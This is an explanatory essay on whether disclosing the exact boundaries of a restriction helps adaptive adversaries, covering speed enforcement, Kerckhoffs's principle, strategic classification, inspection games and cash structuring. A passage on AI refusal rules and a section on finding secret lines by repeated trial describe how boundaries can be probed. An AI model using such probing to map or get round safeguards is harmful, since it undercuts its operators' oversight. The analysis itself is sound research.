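# Whether publishing the exact limits of a restriction weakens it against adversaries who adapt

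## What does it mean to publish the exact boundary of a restriction?

In September 2006 the US Army issued a field manual that lists all 19 interrogation techniques open to American military interrogators. For months, officials had considered moving three new techniques to a classified appendix to hide them from an enemy who routinely read the Army's manuals, but they decided to publish everything. In the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing with Deputy Assistant Secretary Stimson and Lt. Gen. Kimmons* (2006), Lieutenant General Kimmons, the Army's senior intelligence officer, said they did so because allies without access to classified papers needed the text, the Army's own people needed clear training, and the enemy would learn the techniques anyway once interrogators had used them for a while.

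Anyone who sets a restriction that some people will try to get around, such as a police force, tax office, arms inspector or company that runs AI models, has to decide how much of it to make public. Publishing the exact limits may weaken the restriction, because a person who knows a limit can plan around it as well as obey it. But if the limits are secret, honest people cannot tell what the rule-maker expects of them, and outsiders cannot judge whether the restriction is fair.

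### Four things a rule-maker can disclose

The "limits" of a restriction can mean several things, and a rule-maker can publish some while hiding others. Suppose a road has a posted limit of 50 km/h, but the police ignore anyone driving slower than 57. The posted limit is the general rule, and the exact line is 57, the speed at which the police begin to act. The cameras and their locations are the check, which is how the police detect a breach, and the fine is the penalty.

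(Strictly, 50 is a boundary too. The words "boundary" and "line" cover both the point where a case passes from allowed to forbidden and the point where it passes from ignored to acted on. When the two come apart, as they do here, a calculating driver wants to know the second.)

A highway authority can publish the speed limit and the fine but keep its tolerance for speeding secret and move its cameras around. It can also put a warning sign in front of every camera without disclosing the tolerance, or announce the tolerance and hide the cameras. Criminal law rarely hides the penalty, but a private body can easily do so. For example, a website can publish its rules and explain how it looks for breaches without saying whether a breach will lead to a warning or a ban.

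Each of these disclosures helps a driver in a different way. Suppose he would gain *g* from driving fast along a stretch of road. He thinks there is a chance *p* that a working camera covers it and a chance *L* that his speed is over the enforced line, and the fine is *F*. If money is all he cares about, he drives fast when

*g* > *p* × *L* × *F*.

When the authority publishes the camera sites, *p* becomes zero on most of the road and close to one in a few places. When it publishes the line, *L* becomes either zero or one. Suppose the gain is worth 5 euros to the driver, the fine is 100 euros, *p* is 0.2, and he doesn't know the tolerance, so *L* is 0.5 at any speed he is considering. His expected fine is 10 euros, so he keeps to the limit. The authority then announces that the line is 57. At 56 his expected fine falls to zero, so he drives at 56. At 60 it doubles to 20 euros, which gives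 him more reason to stay below that speed. Publishing the line therefore loosens the restriction just below it and tightens it just above. The overall effect depends on what drivers believed beforehand. For example, a driver who thought the police tolerated 70 will slow down when he learns the line is 57.

Whether the driver at 56 is a problem depends on the margin, which is the distance between the enforced boundary and the point where harm begins. If driving on this road becomes seriously dangerous at about 65, the margin is 8 km/h, and a whole town driving at 56 does little of the damage the limit is meant to prevent. With no margin, everyone who drives just below the enforced boundary is also just below the dangerous speed, and a faulty speedometer is enough to put them over it.

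A driver who recalculates in this way is an adaptive adversary, someone who changes their behaviour in response to what they learn about a restriction. The term does not imply malice, and most adaptive adversaries are ordinary people saving time or money. If the authority keeps the boundary secret, the driver can still probe for it, which means testing the restriction with trial cases to find where the boundary is. For example, he might pass a camera at 54, then at 58, and wait to see whether a letter comes.

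He can also game the restriction, which means changing what the rule-maker measures but not what the rule-maker wants to control. A driver who brakes for the camera and speeds up after passing it is gaming the limit, while one who drives at a steady 56 is not, because he has stayed below a speed that the police accept. The difference matters for disclosure because a wide margin protects against people who go right up to the line but not against gaming, where the camera reading no longer has much to do with how fast the person drives.

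### Restrictions on others and on oneself

A speed limit restricts the adversary, but some restrictions apply to the side that sets them. The standard example is rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers when and how they may use force. Suppose sentries are forbidden to fire on a vehicle until it passes a marker 100 metres from the gate, a line their commander drew to protect civilians who take a wrong turning. An attacker who learns of the rule can park at 110 metres, watch the guard change and choose his moment, knowing that they may not shoot him there.

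Many people who learn a speed limit will use the knowledge to comply, which is what the authority wants. An attacker at the gate has nothing to comply with, so his knowledge of the line is almost entirely a disadvantage to the commander. But the civilian driver needs to know about the marker too, and any sign that helps her will help the attacker. Restraint that outsiders cannot see also does little to reassure allies or the public. The interrogation manual is like the sentry's orders, since a prisoner can learn from its list what his captors may and may not do. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Army to Use Geneva Rules for Detainees* that some military officials believed releasing the techniques would make it easier for terrorists to learn to resist them.

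A refusal rule, which states which requests an AI model should decline, resembles both an order to a sentry and a speed limit. It is like the sentry's order because a developer gives it to its own system, and a user who reads it learns which requests the model will still answer. Its purpose is closer to that of a speed limit, because the developer binds the model only to restrain the user. Publishing the rule therefore lets honest users know what to expect, but it also shows dishonest users how close a request can come to the forbidden ones and still get an answer.

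### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long accepted that a system should stay secure when the adversary knows everything about it except a small, replaceable key. A key is a short secret that the sender and receiver feed into the enciphering method, so that the same method gives different results for different pairs of people. This idea is now called Kerckhoffs's principle, and it combines two of the six requirements for a good military cipher that Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883. In the translation given in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, the second requirement is that the system should not demand secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands "without inconvenience". The third is that the correspondents should be able to change the key whenever they like.

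The practical reason is that armies lose equipment and clerks change sides. Correspondents can then pick a new key in minutes, whereas a new method means re-equipping everybody. The security writer Bruce Schneier argues that any part of a system that must stay hidden for the system to be secure is really part of the key, and that a system with many such parts is fragile because the loss of any one of them can break it. *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity* (Schneier, 2002) also points out that the principle is a rule about design, which people who cite it tend to overlook. The designer must assume that the enemy knows the method, but whether to publish it is a separate decision.

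"Security by obscurity" is the usual, mostly scornful, name for protecting a system by hiding how it works. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) applies the experience of computer security to the transparency of AI systems. It distinguishes relying on obscurity as the main protection from adding it as one measure among many. Kerckhoffs's warning is about reliance, which Hall, Mundahl and Park call risky at best and a source of false confidence at worst.

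Their second objection, which also applies to obscurity used as an added layer, is that decades of experience suggest opacity has side effects that weaken designs over time.

Secrecy may still be useful as an added layer. CERIAS, an information-security research centre at Purdue University, has published the argument that secrecy provides some security because it makes an opponent work harder, although security that depends mainly on a secret is brittle. The same argument applies to the hidden limits of a restriction, because an adversary who has to probe for them works harder and gives the defender a chance to notice the probing.

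### Which restrictions have a key?

Kerckhoffs's principle requires a system to withstand attackers' "unhindered probing", as Pavlovic puts it in *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011). A good key makes this possible because it is one of an enormous number of equally good values, and each wrong guess rules out only one of them. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 3 followed by 38 zeros.

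A fixed numerical limit does badly by this standard, even if the number is secret. Suppose a driver knows only that the enforced speed is a whole number from 51 to 70. Because speeds are ordered, each pass in front of a camera can rule out about half of the remaining possibilities, so five passes are enough to find the limit among the 20 candidates. Real probing is slower because some cameras are switched off and each trial above the limit brings a fine, but drivers can also pool what they learn.

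The authority also can't replace the number as freely as a cryptographer replaces a key. Any random string can serve as a key, but the authority chose 57 based partly on where harm begins. If it lowers the number, it fines people for harmless driving, and if it raises the number, it reduces the margin. If it drew the enforced speed at random each morning, the draw would work as a key, but the police would be fining people one day for speeds they had ignored the day before.

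A rule-maker can keep a restriction's limit fixed and public and randomise only the inspections. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes software that has chosen the sites of police checkpoints on the roads into the airport since August 2007. Pita and colleagues assumed that an attacker would watch the police long enough to learn how often each road gets a checkpoint. The attacker still does not know the draw for a particular day. This secret is small, the police replace it constantly, and knowing the method does not reveal it.

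A small case of the game in von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) illustrates the value of keeping a random draw secret. An inspector can make one inspection over two days. The inspectee wants to commit one violation, which gains him 1 if it succeeds and loses him 1 if he is caught, and he can see on the first day whether the inspector has come. If the inspector always comes on Monday, the inspectee waits until Tuesday and gains 1 for certain. By von Stengel's formula, the inspector should instead come on Monday with probability 1/3 and otherwise on Tuesday. An inspectee who violates on Monday then succeeds two times in three, for an average gain of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. If he waits, he gains 1 when the inspector comes on Monday and nothing otherwise, because he then chooses not to violate on Tuesday. His average gain is again 1/3. Knowing the formula and the probabilities doesn't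 help him do better. To raise his gain back to 1, he would need to know the result of the draw in advance.

Many security measures lie somewhere between the cipher and the speed limit. In Schneier's examples, the exact position of each land mine is part of the key. The method for placing mines is less sensitive, though hiding it may still help. Airline security has dozens of secrets, including screening procedures and the exact settings of bomb-detecting equipment, and he saw no way to compress them into one key.

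### Where the security analogy stops

A fixed limit has no key, but that does not show that its owner should hide it, or that hiding it would work. The wider case against obscurity rests instead on the claim that open scrutiny finds faults before attackers can use them. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models this argument as a game. Hackers choose which system to search for flaws, and each one's chance of finding a flaw first depends on their skill relative to others searching the same system. Well-meaning hackers report what they find, while malicious ones exploit it and tend to gain more from it. Closed systems take more effort to examine, which deters well-meaning hackers more than malicious ones. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a malicious hacker is more likely to find the flaw first in a closed system than in an open one. The proof assumes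 that at least some well-meaning hackers can examine open systems without any effort.

A well-meaning hacker's discovery is useful because the owner can then fix the flaw, but a driver who discovers that the police act against anyone driving at 57 has found no flaw to fix. Hall, Mundahl and Park recognise a related difficulty for AI. They note that people game metrics once they know them, and that security research has no good analogue for this problem. After an attacker breaks a cipher, cryptographers can look for a design that resists the attack, but a driver who brakes for a speed camera exposes no fault in it, because the camera has measured his speed correctly.

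Some faults in a restriction can be repaired, though, such as a limit set in the wrong place or wording that leaves a loophole. Schneier names two conditions that make publication worthwhile in cryptography: a large group of people must be able and willing to evaluate the design, and others on the same side must be able to use it in their own work. He thought missile guidance failed the second condition and should stay secret. A speed limit plausibly meets both, since road engineers can study it and other towns can copy it. But engineers who know only the posted limit of 50 cannot tell the authority that the limit it actually enforces, 57, is too high.

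## Does hiding the line stop people from gaming it?

A rule-maker who hides a limit usually hopes to stop people from gaming it. Computer scientists study whether this works in a field called strategic classification. In this field's models, a decision-maker picks a rule for accepting or rejecting people, who then spend money or effort to change whatever the rule measures. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, gives the example of college applicants who retake tests, pay for preparation courses or switch schools to improve their class rank.

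Most of this research assumes that the decision-maker announces the rule before anyone responds to it. Podimata considers this assumption useful for working out what is possible in the worst case but far from realistic, because people seldom know the whole rule. Researchers have proposed several competing models of partial knowledge, but none has become standard. Their results are theorems and simulations, which show what follows from a given set of beliefs and costs but not how often real people hold those beliefs.

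### A worked example

Suppose a school wants to admit every student whose true ability merits a test score of 50 or more. Any student can pay for coaching that raises their score without improving their ability, but raising it by more than 10 points costs more than a place is worth. Scores are whole numbers, and students pay only for points they think they need.

If the school announces a pass mark of 50, students from 40 to 49 buy enough coaching to pass, and the school admits people it didn't want. If it announces 60, students from 50 to 59 buy the points they need, but a student at 49 can only reach 59 and fails. The school then admits exactly the students it wants, although those from 50 to 59 have paid for coaching that taught them nothing.

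Now suppose the school sets the pass mark at 60 but keeps it secret, and the students believe it is 50. Those with scores from 40 to 49 raise them to 50 and still fail. Those from 50 to 59 think they are safe, do nothing, and also fail. Secrecy has stopped the gaming, but the school has also turned away every student who would have reached 60 if the pass mark had been public.

The result depends on what the students believe, as some variations show:

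| Real pass mark | What students believe | Who passes | Mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50, public | 50 | 40 and over | admits 40–49 |
| 60, public | 60 | 50 and over | none |
| 60, secret | 50 | 60 and over | rejects 50–59 |
| 60, secret | 58 | 60 and over | rejects 50–59 |
| 60, secret | 62 | 52 and over | rejects 50–51 |
| 50, secret | 60 | 50 and over | none |
| 51, secret | 50 | 51 and over | rejects 50 |

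Secrecy works when the real pass mark is 50 and students believe it is 60, because those who deserve to pass raise their scores more than they need to and the others give up. It also works when the real mark is 51 and students believe it is 50, because everyone who games the test stops one point short. In both cases the school depends on a particular false belief and loses the benefit when students learn the truth. If they learn that the mark is 51, everyone who starts at 41 or above will pass.

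### The price of opacity

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, measured what a decision-maker loses by hiding a rule. They imagine a firm that builds a rule to withstand people who know it, as the school does by choosing 60, and then keeps the rule private in the hope that it will still work. Write *f* for the real rule, *f̂* for people's estimate of it, and err(*f*, *f̂*) for the share of people the firm misjudges when they respond to the estimate. The price of opacity is then

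err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*),

which is the error under secrecy minus the error when everyone knows the same rule. With one student at each score from 0 to 99, a secret mark of 60 that students believe is 50 has a price of 0.1. The price can also be negative. It is −0.1 for a secret mark of 50 that students believe is 60, since a public mark of 50 would admit ten students wrongly. Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge such cases, and note that a hidden rule can even do better than the best rule the firm could publish.

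In the example, the harm from hiding the mark doesn't shrink quickly as students' estimates improve. Students who think the mark is 58 disagree with the school only about the scores 58 and 59, yet the school still rejects everyone who starts with a score from 50 to 59. Those who pay for coaching aim for the mark they expect, so a slight underestimate leaves all of them just short. Overestimating does less harm, because students who think the mark is 62 overshoot and pass, except for those at 50 and 51, who can't reach 62 and don't try.

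Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose outcome depends on whether they respond to the real rule or to their estimate the enlargement set. They prove that the price of opacity is positive whenever this set holds more than twice the share of people whom the published rule misjudges. In their notation, *E* is the enlargement set, *f*\* is the best rule the firm could publish, ε₁ is the extra error the firm makes because it learned its rule from limited data, and the condition is

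P(*E*) > 2 err(*f*\*, *f*\*) + 2ε₁.

Hiding the rule changes the outcome only for people in the enlargement set, and each change either creates a mistake or corrects one. The corrections can't outnumber the mistakes the published rule makes. So if the published rule misjudges 5% of people, and hiding it changes the outcome for more than 10%, hiding it must create more mistakes than it corrects.

Everyone in the enlargement set, the people whose results change when the rule is hidden, would pass under the published rule and fails under the hidden one. This is because a person who knows the real line will cross it whenever doing so is worth the effort. Someone who has to guess where the line is may fall short of it, but guessing gives them no way to cross that they wouldn't also have under the published rule.

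In one of two tests, Ghalme and colleagues drew true scores from a bell curve centred on zero, counted everyone above zero as qualified, and let people raise their scores by up to 2. A rule built to withstand this gaming needs its line near 2, so almost half the population has to raise their scores to pass. Each simulated person estimated the line from between 4 and 4,096 examples of scored people. The price of opacity was about 0.5 with very few examples and levelled off near 0.3 at around 100, even though the estimates were almost perfect by then.

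The other test used 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, and six features that a borrower could plausibly change, such as card use and the number of credit inquiries. Secrecy added about 9 percentage points of error when borrowers saw few examples and still added about 4 points when they saw 4,096. These increases are smaller than those in the bell-curve test, but they are probably a better guide to practice because that test puts so many people in the range where they must raise their scores to pass. The loan records were real, but Ghalme and colleagues simulated the gaming. They also counted borrowers as qualified if Prosper's system had given them a good risk score, whether or not they later repaid.

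The loan data also included a social network, which let Ghalme and colleagues simulate borrowers who learn the rule from their contacts. One borrower qualified for a loan on her true details, but the lender had refused all but one of her contacts, so she misjudged the rule, changed her details and was refused. In this simulation, secrecy hurts people with few or unrepresentative contacts, while well-connected people work out the rule anyway.

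The firm's underlying problem is that hiding the rule leaves it unable to predict how people will respond. Ghalme and colleagues prove that a firm that could predict those responses would be able to learn a good hidden rule from enough data. The school with the secret mark of 51 can predict its students' responses because it knows they believe the mark is 50, so it can stay a point ahead of them until they stop believing that.

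### Publishing part of the rule

A decision-maker can also publish only part of the information about where its line is. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models people who start with the same beliefs about where the line might be and how likely each possibility is. The decision-maker may announce any list of possible lines, as long as the real one is on it. People rule out the lines that aren't on the list, then raise their scores if the extra chance of passing is worth the effort. Technology firms do something similar when they tell job candidates which topics an interview will cover but not the questions.

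One of their examples shows why a partial announcement can beat both silence and full disclosure. The numbers here are the original numbers multiplied by 100. Two applicants have true scores of 0 and 40, and anyone with a true score of at least 30 deserves to pass. The actual passing line is 50. An applicant gains 100 by passing and loses 1 for each point added to their true score. Both applicants believe there is a 20% chance that the line is at 10, a 10% chance that it is at 50 and a 70% chance that it is at 70.

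If the decision-maker publishes the line, the applicant at 0 climbs 50 points to reach it and passes undeservedly. If the decision-maker says nothing, she finds it worthwhile to climb 70 points to be certain, and again passes. But suppose the decision-maker announces that the line is at either 10 or 50. She now believes there is a two-thirds chance that it is at 10 and a one-third chance that it is at 50. Stopping at 10 has an expected value of 67, or 57 after subtracting the 10 points she climbs, while going on to 50 would leave her with only 50. She therefore stops at 10 and fails. The deserving applicant at 40 can make sure of passing by climbing only 10 more points, so he does. The announcement leaves enough doubt that going all the way to 50 is worthwhile for someone already close to it but not for someone far away.

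In another example from Cohen and colleagues, replacing the best public line with a vaguer announcement raises the share of people judged correctly from 55% to 100%. But that announcement names only the two lines people already had in mind, so it has the same effect as saying nothing, and the improvement comes from people's 90% confidence in the wrong line. To exploit such beliefs, a decision-maker would have to know them accurately. Cohen and colleagues also prove that finding the best announcement is NP-hard for arbitrary beliefs, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They give an efficient method for when people think all the candidate lines are equally likely.

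Their formulas also provide a strong argument for complete secrecy. Suppose the school sets a secret pass mark of 50, and students think it is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 70. Ten points of coaching cost as much as a place is worth but raise a student's chance of passing by at most a quarter. Nobody buys coaching, and the school admits exactly the students who score 50 or more. The public line at 60 selected the same students, but some of them had to pay for coaching to reach it. Secrecy prevents this only if the range of uncertainty is at least as wide as the largest score increase anyone would pay for. Once students narrow the range to less than ten points, coaching is worth buying again.

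### When everyone near the line is hostile

In all these models, disclosure helps some deserving people. The public mark of 60 works better than the secret one because students who score from 50 to 59 deserve a place and need to know how much to raise their scores.

Suppose instead that nobody below 60 should pass. A public line at 60 now lets in undeserving students from ten levels. If the line is secretly at 60 but students believe it is at 50, all of those students fail. Hiding a rule can only turn passes into failures, and here all those failures are correct. The price of opacity is therefore negative, and the condition that Ghalme and colleagues found for a positive price can never hold.

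Cohen and colleagues prove a more general version for a line that sits at or above the point where people begin to deserve a pass. Complete secrecy never wrongly admits more people than full disclosure does, and full disclosure never wrongly rejects more people than any other announcement does. Secrecy can therefore reduce wrongful admissions, but it can also increase wrongful rejections.

The balance depends on who is in the enlargement set and how much each mistake costs. Let *q* be the share of deserving people among those whose outcome changes when the decision-maker hides the rule. If the two mistakes are equally bad, hiding does more harm than good when *q* is above one half. If admitting one hostile person is *k* times as bad as rejecting one deserving person, hiding pays whenever

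*q* < *k* / (1 + *k*).

For *k* = 9, secrecy is worthwhile even if 89% of the people it affects are innocent. For *k* = 999, the threshold is 99.9%. A bank that loses about as much from a bad loan as from turning down a good one should take the price of opacity seriously. This part of the theory gives an airport screener little reason to publish, because a missed bomb is far worse than an unnecessary search.

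The case for secrecy is weaker if the decision-maker can accept a wide margin. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which the line is above the point where people begin to qualify, by the most that anyone could manage to raise their score. No undeserving person can reach it, so publishing it admits none of them. But the margin also shuts out deserving people who can't or won't raise their scores enough. A school can expect ambitious students to make the effort, whereas a harmless traveller on the wrong side of a security rule may not know there is anything to change.

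### Three conditions for harmful gaming

Whether people can exploit a published line also depends on what the rule measures. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, set out three conditions for gaming to do harm. The measurement must be only loosely tied to what the decision-maker cares about, people must be able to change it with reasonable effort and expense, and the change must lead to a wrong decision.

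A decision-maker usually measures a proxy, a stand-in for something it can't observe. An employer, for example, wants to know how well a candidate will do the job. Good performance in a very similar job is a close proxy, and an interviewer's impression of the candidate's energy is a loose one. A loose proxy leaves more room to change the measurement without changing what it stands for. The driver from the previous section who brakes for the camera exploits a loose proxy, because his speed at one spot is a weak predictor of his speed elsewhere.

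Cofone and Strandburg use two terms from economics to explain why gaming depends on how hard a feature is to change. A signal is something a person can influence, and an index is something they can't. If an employer prefers tall candidates for stacking shelves, telling a short candidate so gives her no way to cheat, although it lets her argue that short people reach the lower shelves more easily. People can change some other features only by giving something up. Suppose officials suspect passengers of smuggling drugs if they buy plane tickets at the last minute in cash. A smuggler who learns this could book early by card, but that might mean giving up the business advantages of booking late and paying cash.

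For the same reason, Cofone and Strandburg doubt that people can easily game complicated algorithms. One feature may be easy to change, but changing the final result may require coordinated changes to many features, whose combined effect is hard to predict. However, an algorithm replaces many human decisions at once, and it lacks a judge's ability to notice that everyone has started wearing a suit to the hearing. If there is a way to game the algorithm, it works every time until somebody changes the algorithm.

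The condition about wrong decisions separates gaming from improvement. A student who studies mathematics because she learns that admission depends on it has changed her behaviour in response to the rule, but in a way the college should welcome. Podimata's survey makes the same distinction between features that change a person's real qualifications and those that only change the score.

Cofone and Strandburg conclude that blanket warnings about gaming are exaggerated and that decision-makers can usually disclose a good deal. For example, a parole board could reveal that its algorithm predicts rearrest, which is only a rough proxy for violent crime. Prisoners couldn't use that fact to improve their scores, but they and the public could dispute whether rearrest was the right thing to predict. Cofone and Strandburg support their conclusion with analysis and examples, but they don't measure how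 much gaming follows a disclosure.

The argument is also more convincing for jobs, loans and parole than for policing. Job applicants want the employer to assess them, while offenders want to avoid assessment, and Cofone and Strandburg accept that avoidance is feasible where enforcement is patchy. They also mention an exception to the rule that close proxies resist gaming. Presence at a gang's meeting place may be an excellent sign of involvement in drug dealing, but it stops being useful if the gang learns that the police are watching the place and meets elsewhere.

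People can often adapt to a numerical limit on behaviour easily. Slowing from 58 to 56, for example, takes a driver almost no effort. Complexity also offers less protection when an adversary can submit repeated cases and see the results.

### Finding a secret line by trial

A limit on a single scale is the easiest kind to find. Using the halving method from the previous section, someone can find a line that could be at any of 1,000 places in about ten trials, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

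Now suppose that each breach carries a 20% chance that the decision-maker excludes him for good. About five of the ten trials will land over the line, so he gets through with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. (The number of breaches depends on where the line is. Averaging over all the possibilities gives about 0.35.)

The adversary can reduce the risk by moving up from the bottom one place at a time. He then breaches only once, at the end, but needs about 500 trials on average and 1,000 at worst. One compromise is to go up 32 places at a time until the first breach, then return to the last safe place and go up one place at a time until the second breach.

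| Method | Average number of trials | Breaches | Chance of avoiding exclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halving | about 10 | about 5 | about 0.33 |
| Steps of 32, then single steps | about 32 | 2 | 0.64 |
| Single steps | about 500 | 1 | 0.80 |

So the penalty makes the prober choose between risk and time, but the line can still be found. How much this protects the line depends on the time and money each trial takes. If trials are free and take a second each, a prober can run 500 in under ten minutes, but at a week each, 500 would take almost ten years.

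The table also assumes that the prober sees the result of every trial. Suppose instead that his only sign of a breach is exclusion, which follows one breach in five. He then learns little from a trial without consequences, because he may have crossed the line and been lucky. For 95% confidence that a given place is safe, he needs 14 trials there without being excluded, since 0.8¹⁴ is about 0.04. He can't confirm that he has crossed the line without being excluded. So it matters a great deal whether a restriction produces a visible refusal or a silent flag. Patchy or hidden inspections similarly make the result harder to read.

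Adversaries who share what they learn remove much of the protection that remains. If ten people divide the halving trials among them, about five commit a breach. Each breach carries a 20% chance of exclusion, so the group loses one member on average, and the other nine know where the line is. A single person who can come back under a new name is in much the same position as the group. Even someone who is excluded after approaching the line gradually can tell everyone else where it was.

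Hardt and colleagues, whose 2016 paper set out the standard model of strategic classification, warned that secrecy "is not a robust solution" because information leaks and outsiders can learn a rule from its results. Ghalme and colleagues give the example of SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company that keeps its formula secret. A public campaign collected people's data to try to reconstruct the formula, which is much harder than finding a single line because the formula involves far more than one number.

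A secret line therefore stays secret if testing it takes a lot of resources, if adversaries can't see the results of their tests, or if they don't share what they learn. A decision-maker who can't arrange either of the first two conditions has to rely on the third.

### Lines that change

A decision-maker can also move the line, so that what people have learned goes out of date. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) study a decision-maker who keeps revising its rule and hides the current version. Applicants arrive one at a time and know the earlier rules, as university applicants often know the cutoffs of past years. They respond to a weighted average of those rules. Each rule has γ times the weight of the one that followed it, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes the applicants' memory.

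Shao and colleagues find that hiding the current rule can multiply the number of mistakes in the worst case by 1/(1 − γ), which is ten when γ is 0.9. This happens because applicants keep responding to old rules after the decision-maker has found the right one, and the mistakes continue until their memories fade. For applicants with a very short memory, hiding the rule can instead multiply the mistakes by *k*ᵢₙ, the number of different kinds of applicant that can make themselves look identical.

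This second factor arises because secrecy also makes it harder for the decision-maker to learn. When an applicant can see that she has no way to pass a published rule, she leaves her details alone, and the decision-maker can see whom it has wrongly rejected. An applicant who is guessing at the rule may change her details to no purpose, and the decision-maker then can't tell which of the *k*ᵢₙ kinds of applicant she was. Shao and colleagues add that with some other kinds of learning applicant, the number of mistakes may have no limit.

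These are worst-case results. They assume that a perfect rule exists among the candidates and that the decision-maker chooses its rules without randomness. Like the price of opacity, they also depend on there being applicants who deserve to pass. In the example behind the factor 1/(1 − γ), the decision-maker keeps mistakenly rejecting such applicants because they are still following an old rule. If the people following old rules are hostile, the decision-maker wants them to be confused.

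The answer changes again when the decision-maker draws its rule at random for each applicant. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) compares two ways to do this. In both, an adversary who knows the probabilities chooses the next applicant. In the first, the applicant responds to the probabilities before the decision-maker draws the rule. In the second, the decision-maker draws the rule and shows it to the applicant, who then responds.

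Hiding the randomly drawn rule from applicants turns out worse for the decision-maker than showing it. Ahmadi and colleagues count the mistakes the decision-maker makes beyond those of the best fixed rule. When applicants see only the probabilities, these extra mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of cases, whatever learning method the decision-maker uses. When applicants see the rule itself, and the adversary has fixed their order in advance, the extra mistakes over *T* cases grow roughly as *T*²ᐟ³. Ignoring a factor that depends on the number of candidate rules, that is about 10,000 extra mistakes in a million cases, or 1%, and the percentage keeps falling as cases accumulate. An adversary who adapts along the way raises the total, but the percentage still falls.

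Ahmadi and colleagues explain that openness lets the decision-maker and the applicants cooperate against the adversary who chooses the applicants, while the random draw keeps him from knowing which rule his next applicant will face. The adversary must choose each applicant before the draw, because otherwise he would know the rule every time and the randomness would give no protection. In the two-day inspection game of the previous section, the person who would see the draw also decides whether to commit the violation, so the inspector has to keep the draw secret.

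## What do people do when a legal limit is an exact public number?

The models in the previous section predict that people who know where a limit is will move to the permitted side whenever they would gain more than they lose by moving. Economists look for this in records of what people did. If many people have adjusted to the limit, more cases than expected will fall just inside it, which economists call bunching.

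To say how many cases are too many, a researcher has to estimate what the records would look like without the limit. Suppose the highway authority announces that the police act against anyone driving at 57 km/h or more, and a camera then records these speeds:

| Speed in km/h | 54 | 55 | 56 | 57 | 58 | 59 | 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drivers predicted without the limit | 130 | 120 | 110 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 |
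| Drivers recorded | 130 | 130 | 220 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |

To get the predictions, the researcher excludes the speeds near the line, here 55 to 59, and fits a smooth curve, usually a polynomial, to the driver counts at the other speeds. The researcher then uses the curve to predict the counts from 55 to 59. The excluded range starts below 56 because drivers who aim for 56 can't all hit it exactly. In this example, the camera records 120 more drivers than predicted at 55 and 56, and 120 fewer from 57 to 59, so about 120 drivers seem to have slowed down to get under the line.

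The method assumes that the distribution would be smooth without the limit and that the limit affects only people near it. The first assumption can fail with money, because people favor round sums even when there is no limit. The second fails if a driver who would have done 75 slows to 56, because he adds to the cluster near the limit but is missing from the count at 75, which is outside the range the researcher set aside.

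Kleven (2016) reviews the method in *Bunching* and distinguishes kinks from notches. At a kink, each further step costs more, as when a higher tax rate applies to each extra euro. At a notch, the total cost jumps, as when a driver goes from 56 to 57 and gets the whole fine. The three limits in this section are notches.

A large cluster of people just under a limit doesn't by itself show how strongly people respond to it. They may have responded strongly, or many may have wanted to be near that point anyway. Economists have used this clustering, called bunching, to estimate how much people change their reported income when tax rates change. But *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* (Blomquist, Newey and colleagues) shows that the amount of bunching reveals nothing about this without assumptions about how people differ.

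Bunching doesn't show whether a restriction has failed, either. The drivers at 56 may be doing what the authority hoped for. Whether the restriction has failed depends on how people got to the permitted side and how much harm they can still do there.

### Splitting cash to stay under $10,000

American banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury, under a law that Congress passed in 1970 because criminals were moving money through banks. An honest customer can legally deposit $12,000, and the bank files a report. But someone with $100,000 to hide can split it into eleven deposits of less than $10,000 each, and the banks report none of them. In 1986 Congress made this splitting, known as structuring, a crime. The relevant section of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, applies only when a person splits the money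 to avoid the report.

The leading case, *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), began in October 1988, when Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a casino in Reno. A week later he returned with $100,000 in cash. An official told him the casino would have to report any cash payment over $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check, which a bank draws on its own funds. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks. Since the banks also had to report large cash transactions, he bought checks for $9,500 each, from one bank after another. When he and his wife tried to buy two at the same bank, the staff told them this would require a report, and the couple cancelled. He paid off $76,000 of the debt with eight of these checks.

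A jury convicted him. On appeal he admitted that he had meant to avoid the reports, but argued that the government also had to prove he knew that splitting the money was illegal. The Supreme Court agreed, five to four, because Congress had set criminal penalties only for people who broke the law "willfully".

Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, pointed out that people can have harmless reasons for staying below the line. A shop owner might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week instead of a larger sum once, because she thinks a report would make a tax audit more likely. Others fear burglars or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. Ginsburg also recalled that in 1862 Congress imposed a two-cent tax on checks for $20 or more, and that the Court later saw nothing illegal in paying a $20 debt with two $10 checks.

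According to a footnote in her opinion, the Treasury proposed in 1988 to make banks tell customers about the structuring offence, but withdrew the proposal in 1989. So customers could easily learn about the limit, as Ratzlaf did, without learning that evading it was a crime.

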